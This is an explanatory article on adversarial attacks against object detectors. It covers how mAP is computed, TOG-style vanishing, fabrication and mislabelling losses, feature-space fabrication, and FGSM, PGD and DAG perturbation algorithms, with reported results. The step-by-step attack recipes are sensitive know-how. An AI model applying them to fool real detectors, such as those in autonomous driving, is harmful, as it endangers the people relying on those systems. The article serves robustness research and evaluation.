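# Adversarial attacks on object detectors and how mAP falls as the attack budget grows

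## What a detector outputs and how mAP scores it

An object detector takes in an image and returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class label ("car", "person") and a confidence score. Modern detectors are neural networks and, like the networks that classify whole images, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attack changes the pixels by small, carefully computed amounts, which can make the output wrong while the picture looks much the same to a person. The detector may miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that do not exist. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) lists autonomous driving, video surveillance and medical imaging as applications where such errors pose a security threat.

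The damage an attack does depends on its budget, the limit on how far the attacker may change the image. Researchers usually measure a detector's robustness by raising the budget in steps and scoring the detector at each step with mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detection. To interpret these scores, it helps to know how a detector turns pixels into a final list of detections and what mAP measures.

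Most published measurements use one of two image collections, Pascal VOC or COCO, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Pascal VOC is a set of photographs with labels for 20 object classes, and its 2007 edition has about 5,000 test images. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced COCO with 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images of everyday scenes. COCO's 2017 edition has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with an average of about seven objects per image. Work on driving also uses KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a moving car.

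### From pixels to a list of boxes

The SSD detector is old, but its steps are easy to count, and *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) gives enough numbers to follow one image all the way through.

The network takes a 300 by 300 pixel image and lays 8,732 "default boxes" (called anchors in most other papers) over it, in fixed positions and in several sizes and shapes. For each box, it outputs a score for every class and four offsets, which shift and stretch the box to fit an object. With the 20 Pascal VOC classes plus a "background" class, that makes more than 180,000 class scores per image. Nearly all of the boxes cover background.

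A confidence threshold of 0.01 first removes most of the candidates. The rest still include many near-copies of the same box, because neighbouring default boxes respond to the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these near-copies using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. Within each class, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set value (0.45 in SSD), and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. SSD then outputs the 200 highest-scoring boxes in the image.

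Two hundred boxes are too many for a person to look through, so Liu and colleagues drew only those with scores above 0.6 in their paper's example pictures. The scoring procedure also needs the low-scoring boxes, because it measures how accuracy changes as the confidence threshold falls. A detector may use a much higher threshold in a product than in a benchmark.

Many detectors also output an objectness score, an estimate of whether a box contains any object at all, whatever its class. YOLO, another early design, shows how this enters the confidence score. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes, which gives 98 candidates. They trained the objectness output to equal the probability that an object is present times the IoU between the predicted box and the real one. At test time YOLO multiplies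 this by the class probability:

score for class c = Pr(class c | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

A box with an objectness of 0.8 and a "dog" probability of 0.9 gets a dog score of 0.72, the product of the two. An attacker who wants to hide the dog can lower either number. SSD has no separate objectness output and uses a background class instead.

SSD and YOLO are one-stage detectors, which predict classes and boxes in a single pass. FCOS is also one-stage but has no anchors. According to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), FCOS predicts class scores, the distances to the four sides of a box, and a "centre-ness" score at each location of its internal feature map. The centre-ness score measures how close the location is to the middle of the object. FCOS still needs NMS to remove duplicates.

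Two-stage detectors, such as the standard example Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify those regions. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) reports roughly 20,000 anchors for a typical image of 1000 by 600 pixels. The first stage gives each anchor an objectness score and adjusts its box, and NMS then leaves about 2,000 proposals. In the standard test setting, the 300 highest-scoring proposals go on to the second stage, which assigns a class and refines the box again.

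Detection transformers, the most recent of these designs, drop anchors and usually NMS as well. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented the first, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. It has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each slot outputs either one object or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so the network learns not to report the same object twice. In *NMS Strikes Back*, however, Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained a detection transformer the older way, with several predictions per object and NMS at the end, and gained up to 2.5 points of mAP over one-to-one pairing under the same settings.

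### The three loss terms

A detector learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer. The same number, or a part of it, is what most attacks try to raise. Winter and colleagues split the loss of a modern detector into three terms:

- **Classification loss** measures errors in the class label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for one box is −log p, where p is the probability that the detector gives to the true class.
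- **Localisation loss** measures errors in the box. A common choice is smooth L1, which squares and halves small errors in the box's position and size but grows only linearly for large ones.
- **Objectness loss** measures errors in whether a box contains an object. It is usually a cross-entropy with two outcomes.

In Winter and colleagues' formulas, the classification and localisation terms cover only candidate boxes that training has matched to a real object, while the objectness term covers every candidate, including those on empty background. An attack that raises only the classification and localisation terms therefore does not directly target the background candidates.

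Detectors vary this scheme. SSD has two terms, a localisation loss and a confidence loss that includes the background class. DETR also treats "no object" as a class, and Carion and colleagues divided its weight by ten so that the many empty slots would not dominate training. The original YOLO used squared error throughout, which Redmon and colleagues conceded "does not perfectly align with our goal of maximizing average precision". If lowering the loss is only an approximate way to raise average precision, an attack can succeed in raising the loss and still be less effective at lowering average precision.

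### Average precision by hand

To score a detector, one compares its list with boxes that people drew by hand, the ground truth. A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Every other predicted box is a false positive, and so is a second box on an object that a higher-scoring box has already claimed. A real object that no box matches is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

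precision = true positives / all predicted boxes

recall = true positives / all real objects

Both depend on the confidence threshold. With a high threshold the list is short and mostly correct, but it leaves objects out. A lower one finds more objects and lets in more mistakes. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice. It sorts the boxes by confidence, goes down the list one at a time, and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by how much recall rose at that step:

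AP = Σ (recall at step k − recall at step k−1) × precision at step k

Suppose a set of images contains four real cars, and a detector returns three boxes, all correct, at confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 | yes | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each of the three steps adds 0.25 × 1, so AP is 0.75. The detector produced no false positives, but missing the fourth car lowered its AP by 0.25.

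In the same example, if an attack makes the third box vanish, recall stops at 0.5 and AP falls to 0.50. If the attack instead leaves the three correct boxes alone and adds a false one at confidence 0.95, the false box ranks first, and precision runs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Most evaluation code then smooths the curve by giving each recall level the best precision reached at that level or any higher one. Here that is 0.75 at every recall level up to 0.75, so AP is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. AP uses only the order of the confidence scores, not their size, which is one reason some attacks leave it unchanged.

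The details of the smoothing change AP slightly. Pascal VOC 2007 sampled precision at eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The original three-box list has precision 1 at eight of those levels and 0 at the other three, so its AP under that rule is 8/11, or about 0.73. A two-point difference is enough to confuse a comparison between papers that used different code.

### mAP@50 and COCO mAP

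Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Two conventions are common for the IoU threshold, the minimum IoU at which a box counts as correct. mAP@50 uses a threshold of 0.5, while COCO mAP averages the score over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

A slightly misplaced box shows how mAP@50 and COCO mAP differ. If a predicted box is the same size as a 100-by-100-pixel object but sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. That passes four of the ten COCO thresholds (0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65). If all three boxes in the car example were off by this much, mAP@50 would still be 0.75, but COCO mAP would be four-tenths of that, or 0.30. An attack that only shifts boxes sideways could therefore lower COCO mAP sharply without changing mAP@50.

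Real detectors show a similar gap. On COCO, Liu and colleagues reported that the 300-pixel SSD scored 41.2 on mAP@50 and 23.2 on COCO mAP (papers usually multiply the scores by 100). Faster R-CNN scored 42.7 and 21.9, so it beat SSD on mAP@50 but not on COCO mAP. The dataset matters even more: a 300-pixel SSD trained on Pascal VOC scored 74.3 on mAP@50 on the VOC 2007 test set. A 20-point drop in mAP@50 under attack would be about a quarter of that model's score but nearly half of the COCO model's, so an attacked mAP is hard to interpret without the clean mAP, the score on the unaltered images.

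Authors do not use the names consistently. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024), a user guide for running such models on Intel chips, uses "mAP" for the score at the single threshold of 0.5 and "COCO AP" for the ten-threshold score. Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for an average over several thresholds and write "AP@" plus the threshold for a single one. An "mAP of 40" reported without its thresholds can therefore mean two quite different levels of accuracy.

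According to the documentation for Detectron2's *coco evaluation*, a widely used scoring tool, the result is −1 or "not a number" when the tool cannot compute the score, for instance because the detector made no predictions. An attack that removes every detection could therefore be recorded as a missing value, when the sensible score is zero.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the image, y for its true boxes and labels, θ for the detector's weights and L for the loss. Training holds the images fixed and changes θ to make L small. An attack holds θ fixed and changes the image to make L large. Winter and colleagues put it this way:

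maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, an array with one number for each pixel value, and ε is the budget. The constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attacker can also measure the size of the change in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues write the problem as an equivalent minimisation, with the sign of the loss reversed.

The attacker chooses the loss L in the formula. Maximising the whole training loss makes the output less accurate without targeting a particular kind of error. Other losses are more targeted. For example, one built only from the objectness scores can make objects vanish or appear. mAP itself is a poor choice for L because it comes from sorting and counting boxes over a whole set of images. A tiny change to one pixel normally leaves mAP unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixel.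 The attacker therefore raises a loss instead, and the evaluator then measures the effect on mAP.

To find δ efficiently, the attacker wants the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each pixel value. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute this gradient directly. Without this access, a black-box attacker has to work from the detector's outputs on test images, or compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Many authors add a "grey-box" category for partial knowledge, but its boundaries are unclear. Nguyen and colleagues class an attack called EBAD as black-box, while Winter and colleagues describe it as grey-box in one place and black-box in another. How the perturbation is computed depends on whether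 the attacker can take gradients through the detector under attack.

The most direct defence, adversarial training, consists of training a model on attacked images so that it resists attack.

### Why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers

An image classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack on it either changes that answer or fails. An attack on a detector can succeed in more ways, but it also faces more obstacles, the first being the number of candidate boxes. SSD's training rule matches an object to every default box that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5, and Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that several overlapping boxes could all score highly. On a clean image, NMS keeps the best of these boxes and deletes the others. If an attack lowers only the best box's score, NMS keeps the next-best box instead, and the object is still detected with a slightly different outline.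 To make the object vanish, the attack has to lower the scores of all its candidates at once, and it has to do this for every object in the picture with a single perturbation.

A change to the pixels that raises the classification loss may barely raise the localisation loss, or may even lower it, and the attacker has only one budget for both. It is also less clear what counts as success than it is for an attack on a classifier. Winter and colleagues point out that an attack on a detector may hide an object, change its label or move its box, and they think this is partly why research on robust detectors has fallen behind research on robust classifiers.

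In post-processing, confidence thresholds and NMS either keep or delete each box. Most small changes to the image leave the set of surviving boxes unchanged, until one abruptly removes a box. Gradients don't capture these jumps. An attacker can use the gradient to lower a surviving box's score, but not to find which box would take its place. Attackers often avoid this problem by working on the candidates before NMS, but they are then optimising something other than the list that mAP scores.

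In Faster R-CNN the problem also occurs in the middle of the network. The second stage pools features from the regions that the first stage proposed, so the pixels affect the result by changing both the features and the locations of the proposed regions. Ren and colleagues described a training method that treats the proposed boxes as fixed and ignores the second effect. They found that it gave results close to those of their main method and cut training time by about 25 to 50 percent, and they included it in their released Python code. However, when an attacker computes gradients through code of this type, the gradients leave out whatever the perturbation could achieve by moving the proposals.

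## Choosing the attack's goal and writing it as a loss

An attacker first has to choose which wrong output to aim for, because each requires a different loss. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign in a clean street image. An attack could make it miss all three, report twenty cars that are not there, or label the stop sign as an umbrella.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any of these errors. The attacker only pushes the detector's output away from the correct one, so the resulting error differs from image to image. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran one untargeted attack against Faster R-CNN on four photographs. The detector returned false objects in place of the real ones in three of them, and no objects in the fourth, a picture of two cats.

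The other goals specify the kind of error in advance. In the street scene, a vanishing attack is meant to make the detector return no boxes. A fabrication attack is meant to add false boxes on the road, the buildings or the sky, regardless of what happens to the three real objects. A mislabelling attack keeps the boxes in place and changes either all the labels or only the stop sign's. An attacker can also limit a goal to one class. For example, *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) deals with attacks that make people vanish.

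The names for these outcomes vary. *ODPure* (2026), which covers backdoor attacks, uses "disappearance", "generation" and "misclassification" for the same three. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the detector's training so that a trigger in the image later causes the error. Nguyen and colleagues add a further goal, slowing the detector down, which has little to do with accuracy.

### The TOG losses

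TOG (targeted objectness gradient) is a family of attacks that covers all four goals with one method. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *TOG*, a short technical report, and revised the losses in a longer paper. In the revised version, O is the correct output, ∅ is an empty list, and O* is the correct output with false labels swapped in. L is the detector's whole training loss, and L_obj is the objectness part of that loss.

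| Goal | Loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | L(x + δ, O) | raise |
| Vanishing | L_obj(x + δ, ∅) | lower |
| Fabrication | L_obj(x + δ, ∅) | raise |
| Mislabelling | L(x + δ, O*) | lower |

Whatever the goal, the attacker changes the pixels in small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the budget.

Vanishing and fabrication use the same loss in opposite directions. Against an empty list every candidate box counts as background, so the objectness loss of YOLOv3, the version of YOLO that TOG attacks, becomes

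L_obj(x + δ, ∅) = −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate i. A box on the pedestrian with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and a patch of road with an objectness of 0.01 adds 0.01. Lowering the sum pushes every objectness score towards 0, and raising it pushes them towards 1. The sum covers the candidates before NMS, so a vanishing attack lowers the near-copies too.

YOLOv3 computes Cᵢ by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, and the derivative of each term with respect to that score is Cᵢ itself. Boxes that already look like objects therefore dominate the gradient. This suits a vanishing attack, which has to lower the scores of those boxes. A fabrication attack gets almost no gradient from plain background at first, so the scores of borderline boxes should rise before the rest.

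The mislabelling loss includes the box and objectness terms, which keep the boxes in place while the classification term changes the labels. To make the detector label only the stop sign as an umbrella, the attacker changes that one label in O* and leaves the pedestrian and the car unchanged.

The earlier report used the whole training loss for every goal. This makes little difference for vanishing, because the target is an empty list and the localisation and classification terms have no objects to apply to. For fabrication, Chow and colleagues increased the whole loss relative to the detector's clean output. That is almost the same as the later untargeted attack, and it does not favour false objects over missing ones. The name "TOG-fabrication" can therefore refer to two different attacks.

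Other detectors need different loss terms. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, adapted TOG to five detectors to disrupt one object by changing the pixels of another. For YOLOv3, they used the objectness loss to make an object vanish and the classification loss to change its label. For SSD and RetinaNet, which are both one-stage detectors with a background class, they used the classification loss for both goals. For Faster R-CNN, they combined the first stage's objectness loss with the second stage's classification loss to make objects vanish, and used only the classification loss for mislabelling. Their mislabelling loss has no term to keep the box in place.

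Many detection transformers also lack an objectness output. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) made objects vanish by lowering the box and classification losses against an empty list of target objects. To fabricate objects, they took the detector's clean predictions without the usual confidence threshold, set every score to 1, and lowered the loss against that list. This turns weak guesses that the detector would normally discard into confident detections.

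### Picking the false label

A mislabelling attack needs a false label for each object. TOG uses either the class that the detector ranked second on the clean image or the one it ranked last. Chow and colleagues show both on a photograph of a person on a bicycle. The detector labelled the person a dog and the bicycle a horse when the attack used the second-ranked classes, and labelled both as buses when it used the last-ranked ones.

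The choice of target label determines how much the attack has to raise that label's probability. If the stop sign's second-ranked class has a probability of 0.04, the loss for that label starts at −log 0.04, or about 3.2. For a last-ranked class with a probability of 0.0001, it starts at about 9.2. Chow and colleagues found that most objects took on the target label when it was the second-ranked class. When it was the last-ranked class, fewer than 80 percent did, although almost all objects lost their correct label.

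Even so, targeting the least likely class lowered mAP more than targeting the most likely wrong class on every detector in the study. Any wrong label counts as an error for mAP, and targeting the least likely class probably leaves the correct class with a lower score.

### TOG's original results

Chow and colleagues attacked the full test sets of VOC and COCO, changing each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The table probably gives mAP@50, since its clean COCO score is 54.16 and Li and Shafto report a COCO mAP of only 33.7 for their YOLOv3.

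| Detector and dataset | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second-ranked | Mislabelling, last-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD, 300 pixels, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD, 512 pixels, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
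| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

No detector kept more than 6.23 points under any of the attacks. Scores this close to zero give little evidence about which detector is more robust. The vanishing attack was weakest on the two SSD models, possibly because it had to act through the background class.

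The goals can be distinguished by the number of detections but not by the mAP scores. Chow and colleagues counted the boxes that three of the detectors produced at a range of confidence thresholds. Vanishing sharply reduced the count, fabrication sharply increased it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged.

They also compared TOG's untargeted attack with three older ones on Faster R-CNN. TOG reduced mAP@50 to 2.64, compared with 3.56 for DAG (dense adversary generation), 4.78 for RAP and 18.07 for UEA. These figures aren't directly comparable. DAG's largest pixel change was 0.024, smaller than TOG's, though it took almost five times as long per image. UEA produced its perturbations at 300 by 300 pixels, and Chow and colleagues had to enlarge them to fit the detector's 600 by 600 input.

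The attack's goal makes a clearer difference on newer detectors. Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detection transformers on COCO with their method, AFOG, at the same budget of 0.031. On eleven of the twelve, the vanishing version lowered mAP more than the untargeted one. The gap was widest on DETA, which Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues trained with NMS. Its mAP fell from 62.9 to 25.6 under the untargeted attack, to 3.7 under vanishing and to 4.3 under fabrication. AlignDETR kept 18.1 points under the untargeted attack and less than 2 under each of the others. An evaluator who ran only the untargeted attack would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both models.

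### What "targeted" means

Authors disagree about which of these attacks to call targeted. Chow and colleagues use the word for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, use it only for attacks that make the detector output a particular false class, and call vanishing attacks untargeted. Nguyen and colleagues also require a chosen label, but they count "background" as a label, so they call vanishing attacks targeted.

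Some papers use "targeted" more narrowly. In *GLOW Global Layout Aware Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), a targeted attack tries to make the detector assign a chosen class to one particular object, whose location and true class the attacker knows. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks, applies "targeted" and "untargeted" to each of the three outcomes, which gives six goals. For example, making all the stop signs disappear is a targeted disappearance attack, while making every object disappear is an untargeted one.

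The same attack can therefore be called targeted in one paper and untargeted in another. DAG gives each proposed region a random false label and pushes the region's scores towards it. Chow and colleagues call this untargeted, presumably because the attacker doesn't choose the label for a purpose. Zhang and colleagues call DAG the first targeted attack on detectors, and Nguyen and colleagues also list it as targeted.

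The terms are clearer if "targeted" means that the attacker chooses the kind of error in advance, and "class-targeted" means that the attacker also chooses the false class. Readers can conclude little from a success rate for "targeted attacks" unless they know which of the two it covers.

### Fabricating a chosen object in an empty scene

TOG's fabrication attack makes false objects appear but does not control their class. Its mislabelling attack controls the class but needs a real object to relabel. Neither lets an attacker choose to put a false pedestrian on an empty road, so Zhang and colleagues set out to build an attack that does.

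Their attack works on the detector's internal features, the arrays of numbers that the network computes on the way from pixels to boxes. The attacker picks a guide image that contains the wanted object, say a dog, and runs it through the detector. The attacker then changes the victim image until its features resemble the dog's, by lowering this loss:

L = (1/HW) Σᵢ |wᵢ · (vᵢ − gᵢ)|²

Here vᵢ and gᵢ are channel i of the victim's and the guide's features, and H and W are the height and width of the feature map. The weight wᵢ singles out the features that belong to the dog. It is the product of one factor that is large for channels that raise the detector's "dog" score, which Zhang and colleagues find by taking the gradient of that score, and another that is large at locations where the guide's features are strongly active, since these usually contain an object. Without the weights, the attack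 would also copy the guide image's background. On Faster R-CNN, adding the weights raised the average success rate on COCO from 26.3 to 42.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images from COCO, using eight target classes, and 1,000 from the driving dataset BDD100K, using six. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the chosen object with a confidence of at least 0.5. They compared it with TOG and CAA, a later mislabelling attack that builds on TOG, after adapting both to raise the objectness and the chosen class score together. The table gives average success rates in percent.

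| Dataset and detector | Adapted TOG | Adapted CAA | Feature-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 17.2 | 21.6 | 42.1 |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 99.8 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 60.9 | 69.4 | 90.5 |
| BDD100K, YOLOv5 | 0.2 | 24.4 | 98.3 |

These results come from a budget of 16 brightness levels, about twice what Chow and colleagues allowed. At 8 levels the attack on COCO still succeeded 96.1 percent of the time on YOLOv5 but only 8.0 percent on Faster R-CNN. At 4 levels the rates were 48.3 and 0.8 percent.

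The method can also produce one perturbation for many images. Zhang and colleagues computed such perturbations on the 1,000 COCO images and added them to 200 new ones. The attacks succeeded 78.8 percent of the time on YOLOv5 and 42.6 percent on Faster R-CNN. The outline of the target object is visible in some of these perturbations, which suggests that they contain the object's features and depend little on the scene.

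The comparison with TOG is weaker evidence. Adapted TOG had a success rate of 0.2 percent on YOLOv5, which Zhang and colleagues think is because the objectness and class scores come from the same output layer and their gradients may conflict. But YOLOv3 also predicts both together, and the original TOG reduced its mAP@50 to almost zero. The low success rate may therefore be due more to how they adapted TOG than to a general limit on attacks through the output layer.

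mAP would barely register an attack of this kind. COCO has 80 classes, so even if false dogs reduced the AP for "dog" from 100 to zero, mAP would fall by only 1.25 points.

### Human labels or the detector's own output

The untargeted and mislabelling losses need a reference output, written as O in the TOG formulas. It can come from human labels or from the detector's own predictions on the clean image. The vanishing loss needs neither, because its reference is always the empty list.

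Li and Shafto treat the detector's predictions on clean images as correct, reasoning that an attacker will seldom have human labels. Yahn and colleagues do the same when no labels are available. Someone measuring robustness on VOC or COCO has the labels and can use either those or the predictions.

Human labels and the detector's own predictions differ as references wherever the detector was already wrong. Suppose it misses a bicycle in the street scene and reports a false dog in a shadow. If its predictions are the reference, the dog counts as correct and the bicycle as background. An untargeted attack can then raise the loss by removing the dog or by making the detector detect the bicycle. Either change would normally raise mAP, because mAP is measured against the human labels. Using human labels as the reference avoids this problem, so they are better for estimating the worst case. The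 detector's own predictions are closer to what a real attacker would have. The difference between the two should grow with the number of mistakes the detector makes on clean images.

The two TOG papers don't show how much this matters in practice. In the earlier one, Chow and colleagues raised the whole loss against the 512-pixel SSD's own predictions, which lowered its mAP@50 to 8.34. The later paper's untargeted attack, whose formula uses the true labels, lowered mAP@50 to 0.74 on a model with the same clean score. But mAP@50 under the vanishing attack also fell between the papers, from 9.90 to 6.23, and that attack uses neither predictions nor true labels as its reference, so something else in the code or settings probably also differed.

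The choice of reference also affects success rates. For vanishing and mislabelling, Chow and colleagues measure the share of clean detections that disappear or take on the chosen label, so objects the detector missed before the attack are not counted. An attack that removes every detection therefore has a 100 percent success rate whether the detector originally found half of the objects or all of them, although mAP falls much further in the second case. For fabrication, they measure the share of images in which the number of detections rises, even by one.

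## Computing the perturbation from gradients

Once the attacker has a loss, they need to find pixel changes that raise it as far as the budget allows. Even the small SSD takes in 300 × 300 × 3 = 270,000 pixel values, far too many to test one at a time. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all of them in a single backward pass through the network. All the attacks below start from this gradient. They differ in how often they recompute it, how they turn it into a step, and when they stop.

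### One signed step

The simplest attack computes the gradient only once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, θ, y))

To raise the loss, the attacker adds ε to each pixel value where the loss gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Attacks that lower a loss, such as TOG's vanishing attack, reverse the signs.

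FGSM ignores the size of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. A perturbation δ changes that score by w · δ. An L∞ budget lets each pixel value change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change, so the score rises most when every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is then ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixel values.

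With ε = 8, weights of size 0.001 and the SSD's 270,000 pixel values, the score rises by 2,160. Random noise of plus or minus 8 at every pixel value typically changes it by only about 4, because most of the contributions cancel out. A perturbation too faint to notice can therefore change the output completely, even though equally strong noise has almost no effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them. They first tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images. Both attacks used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is large, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white.

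The gradient at the clean image becomes a less accurate guide to a deep network's behaviour as the pixels move away from that image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM on Inception v3, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. It halved the classifier's accuracy at a budget of 2 brightness levels, but raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, likewise gives an error rate of 63 to 69 percent for budgets from 2 to 32. Above 32, accuracy fell towards zero, but the noise also made the pictures unrecognisable to people.

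### Many small steps

One remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, which Kurakin and colleagues called the basic iterative method (BIM). They changed each pixel value by 1 brightness level per step and clipped the result to stay within ε of the original. Their rule for the number of steps gives 10 at a budget of ε = 8. For budgets below 48, BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did.

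Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for measuring robustness. With the clipping to valid pixel values written out, it has four parts:

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the clean image x. This gives x⁰.
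2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient at the current image xᵗ and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. **Projection.** Move any value that is now more than ε away from its clean value back to the edge of the budget.
4. **Clipping.** Move any value below 0 or above 255 back into that range.

The attacker repeats the last three parts for a fixed number of steps. As a formula, with Π for the projection:

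xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, θ, y)) ) )

Suppose one pixel has a clean value of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Its value must stay between 112 and 128. If the gradient at this pixel is positive at every step, and the attack starts from the clean value to keep things simple, the pixel moves like this:

| Step | After the signed step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | 124 | 124 |
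| 3 | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | 130 | 128 |

The pixel reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. A random start changes the number of steps but not the end point. From 115 the pixel needs seven steps, and from 112, the worst case, it needs eight. The number of steps times α should therefore be at least 2ε, a condition that may fail if an evaluator raises the budget without changing the other settings. A pixel with a clean value of 250 could reach 258 within the budget, but clipping stops it at 255.

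The gradient's sign can change between steps. By the third step the other pixels have also moved, and the loss may now rise if this pixel gets darker. PGD would then move the pixel from 124 back to 122. FGSM is the same procedure with one step of size 8 from the clean image, so it would move the pixel straight to 128.

For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign, so pixels with larger gradients change more. If the total perturbation's L2 norm exceeds the budget, the projection scales the whole perturbation down by the same factor instead of clipping each pixel separately.

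PGD can stop at a local peak, because the loss may have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs). The loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They then restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. The perturbations were very different, so the attack had found many peaks of similar height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

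The conjecture is less certain for detectors, because a detector's loss sums terms from thousands of candidate boxes, while the loss in these experiments came from a single label. Running PGD from several random starts is a simple check. If the runs end at very different losses, one run is not enough to estimate the worst case.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, adapted the iterative approach to images with many objects. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), attacks the class scores that Faster R-CNN gives to its proposed boxes. It works as follows:

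1. Run the detector's first stage on the clean image and keep the proposed boxes that cover a real object.
2. Give each box a random wrong label. DAG shuffles the list of classes once per image, so all the dogs in a picture might become chairs.
3. Find the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly.
4. For each of these boxes, compute the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. Add up the gradients.
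5. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 brightness levels, and add it to the image.
6. Go back to the third step. Stop when no box still has its correct label, or after 150 iterations.

Boxes that the detector already misclassifies drop out of the sum, so the attack concentrates on the rest. A box returns to the sum if a later step restores its correct label. Unlike PGD, DAG also keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so a pixel value whose gradient is a tenth of the largest moves by only 0.05 levels.

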